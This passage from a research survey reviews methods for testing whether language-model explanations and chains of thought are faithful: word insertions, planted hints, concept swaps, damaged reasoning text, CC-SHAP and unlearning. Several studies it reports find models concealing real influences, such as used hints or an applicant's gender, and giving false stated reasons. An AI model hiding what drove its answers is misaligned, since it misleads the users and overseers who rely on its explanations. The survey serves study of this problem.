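| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the insertion test and the worst correlation. Its explanations mention most of the influential words because they repeat large parts of the question, including words that had no influence.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the work to 75 models and found that the simple yes/no correlation in the worked example predicts 92% of the variation in the version with probabilities. According to them, Parcalabescu and Frank had said that using probabilities is one thing that separates a faithfulness test from a self-consistency test. That argument is much weaker if the probabilities hardly affect the result.

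They also found that the correlation depends on how often insertions change the answer, which is a weakness. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. The table below applies their formula to two invented models. The wordy model mentions 60% of influential words and 20% of the others, as in the worked example, and the terse model mentions 30% and 2%.

| Share of insertions that change the answer | Wordy model | Terse model |
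|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models behave the same way in both rows, but the ranking reverses. When influential words are rare, the correlation mostly penalizes unnecessary mentions, so the terse model scores higher even though it leaves out 70% of the influential words.

Siegel and colleagues instead ask each model for explanations of five different lengths. For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then measure the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means the explanations don't distinguish the two kinds of word, and 1 means they do so perfectly. The wordy model above would score 0.70 from its single point, no matter how rare influential words were.

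Larger models in each family scored better on this measure, and models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues warn against assuming the same when people would object to a model's real reason. On commonsense questions, an accurate model's real reason is probably also the one people find convincing, so training a model to please its users doesn't conflict with faithfulness.

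### Are the insertions too strange?

Random insertions produce sentences like "A model is smilingly doing a shoot". Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge how natural the results were and kept only the top 5%, because even the top 20% contained many very unnatural sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that such edits produce texts that differ from those models normally process.

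The same complaint applies to deletion tests for highlights, but it is less damaging here. A deletion test judges a highlight of the original text by the model's response to a text with words removed. In the insertion test, the model explains its answer to the altered text itself. That answer did depend on the inserted word, so an explanation that omits the word is incomplete, however odd the sentence is. It is still uncertain whether a model that fails to mention "smilingly" would also fail to mention a more ordinary influence, such as a job applicant's gender or the user's own opinion.

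### Planting a hint

The hint test uses influences of this more ordinary kind. It goes back to 2023, when Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and examined the resulting chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the model several solved multiple-choice questions and reordered the options so that the right answer was always (A). Such features could change the model's answer to the next question, but the reasoning text rarely mentioned them.

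*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the test to reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic compares the method to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and checking whether the student admits to using it. Each test case works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
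2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

Some of the six kinds of hint pointed to the correct answer and some to a wrong one. One, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, was "A Stanford professor says the answer is A". Another was a message that the model had unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In most settings the rate was at least 1% but often below 20%.

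Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got a more favourable result with their own set of cues. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The two studies are compatible, because a reasoning model can mention the hints it uses far more often than an ordinary model does and still leave out many of them.

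*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that such tests become uninformative as models improve, because better models no longer follow the cues and so have nothing to acknowledge. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness at the time. But the tests still worked on open-weight models in early 2026. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 such models 498 questions with five kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of all combinations of model, question and hint.

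### What counts as acknowledging a hint

How often these 12 models acknowledged the hints depends on who is judging. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the same 10,276 reasoning texts and classified them in three ways:

- A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the texts without a match, found one in 82.6%.
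- A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 69.7%. Young intended it to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and not just whether the text mentioned it.

The gap between the second and third methods varies greatly with the kind of hint:

| Hint | Search and vote | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
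| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |

(The paper's separate figures for the phrase search average about 82% across these hints, which doesn't fit its overall rate of 74.4%, so the table leaves them out.)

For the professor's opinion, the search and vote found an acknowledgement in 883 texts where the judge found none, and the reverse happened only twice. The search patterns listed in *Lie to Me* help explain this. One of them is "stanford professor", so a text that names the professor passes whatever else it claims. A model might write "The Stanford professor suggests A, but let me work it out myself", give a weak argument for A, and answer A. The phrase search would count this as faithful, even though the model denies relying on the hint, which misleads the reader more than not mentioning it would.

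The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 with the search and vote (98.9%) but seventh with the Sonnet judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. With the Sonnet judge, the models range from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% or 74.8% on these questions, depending on the method, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. They also used different prompts and a different model version, so the judging may not explain the whole difference.

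Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct and recommends reporting a range. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves hint tests out of its comparison of six measures because of this sensitivity. The stricter standard is better for judging whether an explanation is faithful, since a faithful explanation has to present the hint as a reason. But it replaces a transparent word search with the judgement of another language model, whose own standard is hard to inspect.

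### Changing a whole concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes details already in the question instead of adding a hint. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

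To find such patterns automatically, they have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collect 50 responses to each version and compute two numbers for each concept. The first is its effect on the answers:

effect = average over changed questions x′ of D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here x is the original question and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if the change makes no difference. The second number is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. Because 50 responses give a noisy estimate, a statistical model also pools information from similar concepts in other questions.

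In one question from a dataset designed to reveal social bias, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. Each cell gives the effect, then the share of explanations that cite the concept.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
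|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who was asking for help. The situation was no less ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to their refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid such questions when they involve social groups, and that the explanations hide this.

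GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 on this question even though it almost never cites wealth, which had an effect three-quarters as large as that of the men's actions. A correlation over only three concepts can be high even when an explanation omits the one with the second-largest effect, as long as it gets the largest right. The numbers for each concept are therefore more useful than the score, especially when the omitted concept matters to users.

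The method also found omissions in models' explanations of their answers to medical exam questions. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses food. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

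GPT-3.5 averaged 0.75 on social bias and 0.50 on medicine over 30 questions from each dataset, ahead of GPT-4o (0.56 and 0.34) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.62 and 0.30). The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the older model was more faithful. Still, the newer models didn't show the advantage that Siegel and colleagues found for more capable ones. The choice of tasks may explain this, since the bias questions contain weak evidence that a model can cite instead of its real reason.

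Changing one concept while holding the rest fixed is also difficult. Matton and colleagues note that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records.

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

All of these tests count it as a failure when an explanation omits something that influenced the answer, but every explanation omits some influences. An answer also depends on the question's grammar and the order of its sentences, which nobody wants listed. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, a post by an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. Models use it for work that needs memory or planning. Using a hint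 like "the answer is A" needs neither, so a model could use the hint without writing about it, and what it did write could still be accurate.

This is a good objection to calling every omission a false account, but researchers can sometimes show that the stated reason is false as well. Siegel and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B answered "neutral" with 99.8% confidence, explaining that he might be sweeping inside. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model answered "entailment" with 93.8% confidence and explained that sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors". The man was sweeping in both versions, so if that had been enough for the model to answer "entailment", it would have done so the first time.

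The nursing example is similar. When the 54-year-old was a woman, one explanation cited her age and experience as an advantage. Age may have played some part, but it can't explain why the preference reversed, because the male applicant was the same age and usually lost. The explanations therefore left out gender and gave another reason in its place.

Hint tests could make the same distinction, which acknowledgement rates do not capture, by comparing the reasoning texts with and without the hint. If a model accepts a step in one text that it rejected in the other, the argument is probably a justification for the hinted answer. If the model stops calculating and gives the answer, the text is incomplete but contains nothing false.

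The difference between a false explanation and an incomplete one matters less to someone who relies on the explanation. In either case, an employer who reads only about skills and experience will assume that gender played no part.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning the right things

The correlation between influence and mention can also serve as a goal for training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a reward for good ones. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3:

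1. Run the original model on a question with and without an insertion. If its answers differ, the insertion was influential.
2. Give the model the altered question and its answer, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence. Otherwise, the reward is 0.
4. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.

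Half of the insertions were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average only 0.5. Some models were trained with random adjectives and adverbs as insertions, and others with opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is B", where the suggested answer was always wrong. The training tasks were e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. The unfamiliar tasks were ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows the correlation between influence and mention before and after training.

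| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

Training on either kind of insertion produced large gains on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, training on opinions helped Llama somewhat and Qwen a great deal. Training on random words helped little, and both models' correlations stayed below 0.1.

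The models may have done better with opinions because they could follow an easy rule of mentioning the teacher whenever their answer agrees with the teacher's. A model that switches to a suggested wrong answer was probably influenced by the suggestion, and one that gives a different answer probably wasn't. Both the opinion and the answer are in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so it can follow this rule without any information about how it decided. Such explanations would still be useful to a reader, but they would not show that the model had learned to detect influences on its own decisions. Random words allow no similar rule, which would explain why that training hardly carried over. Scoring the rule without a model would show how much of the gain it accounts for.

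Cheah and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of insertion helped with the other. They report that Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and take this as a hint that it had learned a general link between influence and disclosure. But in their results table, 0.178 is the score on random words after training on opinions, and the score for the reverse is only 0.057. Qwen showed no clear transfer either way, so there is little evidence of a general ability.

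In another experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Qwen's answers about random words then correlated with the truth at 0.552 on familiar tasks, but only 0.115 on unfamiliar ones. The models trained this way still failed to mention the influences in their explanations. They often wrote generic explanations, or even stated that the word had not affected their decision.

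Before training, the researchers identified which insertions were influential. They did not update this list as the model changed, so a word that changed the original model's answer may no longer change the trained model's. They acknowledge that some of the gains may therefore come from changes in the models' decisions rather than better disclosure.

The reward also has the weakness that Young found in phrase searches, because it checks only whether a word appears. One question was about Remy, a man in a hurry to give directions, and the inserted word was "tutorially". After training, Llama earned the full reward for an explanation in which Remy gives directions without worrying about whether they are "organized in a tutorially fashion". Nothing in that explanation indicates that the word changed the answer.

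## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about an invented people, 30% of whom own at least one TV. Of those owners, 24% have at least four, and the model must work out what percentage of all the people that is. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and chose that option. If it had no other way to get the number, its answer depended on the written calculation.

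An answer can depend on the written reasoning, as causal faithfulness requires, even if the text doesn't describe the model's reasons accurately. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option A, and the model writes a weak argument for A without mentioning the professor. If removing the argument changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, even though the text omits the hint that prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence that this happens. They separated the part of a hint's influence that passes through the reasoning text from the part that bypasses it, and found that a text could carry some of the influence without mentioning the hint.

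Written reasoning can also be accurate but unnecessary. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris is the capital of France" and then answer "Paris". The sentence may state the knowledge the model used, but the answer would have been the same without it.

### Four ways to damage the text

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 reasoning texts for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and changed them in four ways:

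- **Early answering:** cut the text off after a given sentence and ask for the answer immediately.
- **Adding a mistake:** have another model put an error into one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and then ask for the answer.
- **Paraphrasing:** have a model reword the beginning of the text without seeing the question, and let the original model continue.
- **Filler:** replace the whole text with dots.

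In the TV example, the added mistake was that 20% of TV owners have at least four, instead of 24%. The model then calculated 20% of 30%, which is 6%. None of the options was 6%, so it chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.) The answer changed, so the model was using its text. But nothing in the text explains why it went from 6% to 4.67%.

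The other two changes test whether the text helps in hidden ways. If the wording contained information that a human reader would miss, like the codes in select-predict models, paraphrasing should lower accuracy, but accuracy stayed about the same. If the extra tokens helped simply by giving the model more computation, dots should help too, but they brought no improvement. Neither possibility therefore explained why reasoning helped this model.

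The table shows five of the eight tasks. The first two columns of figures are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or added a mistake. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
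| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Choosing a text's ending (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model hardly used its written reasoning on science questions that it could already answer. But depending more on the reasoning didn't always mean benefiting more from it. The logic questions had the second-highest dependence, yet reasoning raised accuracy on them by only about a point. On HellaSwag, the model did worse with reasoning, so some of the texts it depended on must have misled it.

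Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often the answer with reasoning differed from the answer without it. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as the models got larger or the sums got easier. The paper concludes that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, but it measured how much the models' answers depended on the text. A large model that can add two numbers without writing anything down would score zero on this measure even if its written steps matched its internal ones.

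These results are from 2023, before reasoning models, and four sentences is very short for a chain of thought today.

### The same tests on open models

Parcalabescu and Frank later ran these tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples that passed. An example passes the first three tests if the answer changes, and passes the paraphrasing test if the answer stays the same.

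| | Llama 2 7B | Falcon 40B | Falcon 40B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 53 | 1 | 46 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Adding a mistake | 58 | 3 | 52 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 88 | 51 | 100 |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, never changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to its text. It therefore failed three of the tests completely and passed the paraphrasing test every time. A high paraphrasing score can mean that a model responds to the meaning of its text rather than the wording, or that it ignores the text.

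An unchanged answer is ambiguous in the other tests too. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that these tests assume the model needs its reasoning to answer correctly. If the model can also answer directly from the question, damaging the written reasoning may not change the answer, even if the model normally uses that reasoning. Deletion tests for highlights have the same problem when either of two words is enough to produce the answer.

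### Closing the direct route

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to remove this second route. They call a chain of thought faithful only if the question affects the answer through the text alone. With x for the question, z for the reasoning and y for the answer, this means

p(y | x, z) = p(y | z)

One method trains the model on reasoning texts paired with misleading questions or no question, and on altered texts that lead to a different answer. It then blocks the model's attention to the question while the model writes its answer. The reported overall faithfulness scores were 37% higher on average than with the strongest competing methods.

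This definition is demanding. In the TV example, the reasoning text would have to include the letter of the chosen option, because the model could no longer look up which letter belongs to 7.2%. The model formed its internal representations of the reasoning text while it could still read the question, so even with the block in place, they may contain details from the question that the text never mentions. Wang and colleagues accept this and count such details as part of the reasoning. When they deleted the question entirely, accuracy and faithfulness were both lower.

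An answer that depends only on the text could still depend on the wrong part of it. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) identify, for each step in a text, a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure how much the model's prediction of the step also depends on earlier steps outside this set. For example, if a remark about rich people owning many TVs strongly affected the model's calculation of 24% of 30%, this would count as unfaithful, because the calculation doesn't follow from the remark.

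On mathematical questions and questions that require several facts, answers with more of this hidden dependence were consistently more uncertain. The dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness, so a correct answer is little evidence that the model relied on the argument it wrote.

### Which input words matter for the answer and for the reasoning

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't require changing the text. It compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation, whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Each input token's contribution to an output is measured by its Shapley value. To estimate this value, they hide various sets of the other tokens and average the change in the output's probability when the token is added back. An input of p tokens has 2ᵖ possible sets, so they sample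 only 2p + 1.

The score is then calculated as follows:

1. Compute the Shapley value φⱼ of every input token j for the answer, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that they are proportional, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

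Suppose the input has three tokens, with contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the explanation. The score is

(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5) / (√0.46 × √0.38) = 0.16 / 0.418 ≈ 0.38

The third token mattered most for the explanation but counted slightly against the answer, which keeps the score low.

On e-SNLI, ComVE and a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, the 11 models' average scores were all between −0.21 and 0.35. The models therefore used the input quite differently for the answer and the explanation. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the base versions, and size made no clear difference. The scores were more stable than those of the other tests, whose results changed when a model happened to write a different explanation.

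A low score is harder to interpret for a chain of thought than for a justification written after the answer. A model might calculate 7.2% in its reasoning text and then copy that number as its answer. It needs "30%" and "24%" from the question to write the text, but may not need them again to choose the answer. If the measurement hides parts of the question while keeping the reasoning text fixed, the two lists could differ because the answer depends on the text.

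### Is this only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank also apply their objection about self-consistency to the text-damage tests and to CC-SHAP itself. They consider passing such tests necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the answer and the explanation could still come from separate processes.

This objection is strong against the claim that the text describes how the model reasoned. The TV experiment showed that changing 24% to 20% changed the answer, but it didn't show what the model did internally with either number. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the answer depended on the text. The researchers changed the text and kept the question the same, so that change caused the new answer, whatever the mechanism.

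It also isn't clear that an accurate explanation must pass these tests. "Paris is the capital of France" could accurately state the model's reason and still fail early answering, because the model didn't need to write it to reach its answer.

### Removing the knowledge instead of the text

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, designed a test that can handle the Paris case. They observe that deleting a sentence from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it, which the model can still retrieve from its parameters. So they change the parameters:

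1. The model writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, they train a fresh copy of the model to make its content words less probable. They adjust only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. They ask the altered copy the original question and have it answer without writing any reasoning.
4. If the answer changes, the sentence counts as faithful. One faithful sentence is enough for the whole chain to count as faithful.

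To check that the altered model was otherwise intact, Tutek and colleagues also gave it 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, at least 94.8% of its answers to these questions stayed the same.

They tested four open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets and ran the added-mistake test on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of chains that passed each test on two of the datasets.

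| | OpenBookQA: unlearning | OpenBookQA: mistake | StrategyQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.6 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 35.7 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 46.2 | 38.5 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons across the four datasets. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. An answer can survive because the text was unfaithful, because the unlearning failed, or because the model had a second way to reach it.

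The figures could also be too high, because general damage to a model can change its answer. On StrategyQA, unlearning one sentence changed 3.7% of Mistral's answers to the other questions. The chains have about five sentences, and a chain passes if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If the changes were independent, general damage alone would let 1 − 0.963⁵ ≈ 17% of chains pass. That is well below 48.2%, so general damage can't explain most of the result, though the damage may be greater on the question that supplied the sentence.

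Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between how strongly a sentence was unlearned and how often answers changed, which they take as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more general damage, which would produce the same correlation. The new reasoning that the altered models generated is better evidence. When the answer had changed both with and without reasoning, the new text supported a different answer from the original text in 67% to 94% of cases, as judged by a language model. Unlearning had therefore changed the reasoning along with the answer.

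The altered model answers without writing anything, so the test shows that the knowledge in the text also matters when the model answers directly, not that the answer depends on the text. For this reason, Tutek and colleagues use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. This excludes many questions where the written steps matter most, such as calculations the model can't do without writing them down.

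People also rated how well individual sentences supported the model's answer. The correlation between these ratings and the effect of unlearning the sentence was only 0.15, so people's sense of which step matters is a poor guide to which knowledge the model needs.

### Do the measures agree?

Zaman and Srivastava ran a filler test and an unlearning test on reasoning texts that had failed a hint test. In many settings, more than 20% passed the filler test, and the highest rate was 60%. For every task and type of hint, at least half of the Llama 3.2 3B texts that were suitable for the unlearning test passed it. Gemma 3 4B did comparatively well on the filler test and badly on the unlearning test, so which model looks more faithful depends on the test.

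Some of this disagreement follows from how the tests are defined. A text passes the filler test if replacing it with dots changes the answer, while the unlearning test uses only questions where leaving the text out does not change the answer. Replacing a text with dots is not quite the same as leaving it out, but few texts can both pass the filler test and qualify for the unlearning test. The tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

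Sun and colleagues asked whether training a model to do better on one measure also improves its scores on the others. Their method, FaithMATE, has the model write several reasoning texts for each question and scores them with one measure. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring text or to prefer that text to the lowest-scoring one. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets (OpenBookQA and LogiQA) and six measures: the four text-damage tests, CC-SHAP and unlearning. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation.

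| Trained on | Evaluated on | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Text-damage tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 cases (85%) |
| A text-damage test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| A text-damage test | Another text-damage test | 96 of 144 (67%) |

If training had no systematic effect on the other measures, about half of the cases should improve by chance. Gains on one text-damage test carried over least reliably to the other text-damage tests, even though all four damage the same text.

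Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable training target, but the first two rows are almost equal. Their case depends more on how much the gains varied. On OpenBookQA, training on filler raised the unlearning score, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, by 0.040 on average, while training on added mistakes raised it by 0.010. All of these effects are small. Even training directly on the unlearning measure raised it by only about 0.05.

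The gains can be uneven, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA show. Each score is the average drop in the probability of the original answer after the text is damaged or paraphrased. Higher is better for the first three scores, and 0 is best for paraphrasing.

| Trained on | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
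| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled that score, but it slightly worsened the early-answering score and moved the paraphrasing score further from 0. Across all models and datasets, it worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model does well on the added-mistake test by reacting to changes in its text, and on the paraphrasing test by ignoring them. A perfect model would react only to changes in meaning, but training can also make a model more sensitive to any change.

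The disagreement has practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues studied explanations written after the answer, using two faithfulness measures to choose worked examples for prompts. The measures often rated different explanations as the most faithful, so they selected different examples, which affected how much the examples helped the model on new questions.

### Testing the measures on a known reason

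When two measures disagree, researchers need cases where they know the model's reason. An earlier study, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), creates such cases by giving models false facts. Suppose one copy of a model learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

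The table shows how often the measures did so on two of the four tasks, for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 0.50.

| | Fact-checking: Qwen | Fact-checking: Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen | Counting objects: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
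| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, significantly better than guessing in 5 of the 8 combinations of model and task. Even in its best result in this table, it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher, or didn't distinguish it from the faithful one, about 4 times in 10. Filler was the best measure for Qwen on fact-checking but the worst for Gemma on the same task. Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filler and early answering are among the most reliable measures, and use them as their main tests, but the results for Gemma don't support that claim.

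Measures that give only a yes or no did far worse, and the word-insertion test scored 0.000 throughout. Much of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure, so a test that returns the same result for both explanations scores 0 instead of 0.50. The text-damage tests in the table avoid most ties by measuring changes in probability.

It is also unclear how well the false facts worked. In the main experiments, the researchers put these facts in the prompt without changing the model's parameters, and they wrote the explanations themselves. As a check, they tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time on a task about analogies, where the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful. Even when the model gave the matching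 explanation a higher probability, it may have answered for another reason.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses labels instead of edited models. It contains more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models in four domains, each marked as faithful or unfaithful, with the reasons for the label and the steps that support it. It compares eleven methods for detecting the unfaithful ones. These labels can help find chains with visible faults, such as a conclusion that contradicts earlier steps. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, nobody can confirm that an explanation is faithful by reading it.

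### What a single score supports

If adding mistakes to a model's written reasoning changes 30% of its answers, those answers depended on the altered sentence or on what the model wrote after it. In the other 70% of cases, the model may have ignored its text, reached the answer another way, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. A model that corrects its text is using it, but the test counts the unchanged answer as a failure, so the result doesn't mean that 30% of the model's reasoning is faithful.

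If a second model scores 20%, it may rely less on its written reasoning, or the questions may be easier for it, so the comparison also requires each model's accuracy without reasoning. If training raises the score from 30% to 50%, the developer can claim an improvement on this test. To claim more, the developer needs at least one measure that the training didn't target, preferably one that rewards something other than sensitivity to damaged reasoning.

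None of these scores would reveal an influence like gender in the nursing example, because gender could shape the written argument and the answer could still depend entirely on that argument.

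## Does an explanation help a reader predict the model?

An employer who reads why a model rejected one applicant will use the explanation to guess how the model will treat the next one. This suggests judging explanations by their simulatability. By this test, an explanation is informative about a model if readers who see it predict the model's answers better than readers who don't. The reader can be a person or another language model, and has to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is right.

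### When the explanation gives away the answer

In early tests, the observer predicted the model's answer to the same question the explanation was about. One CoS-E question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can pick the model's answer from this sentence without reading the question.

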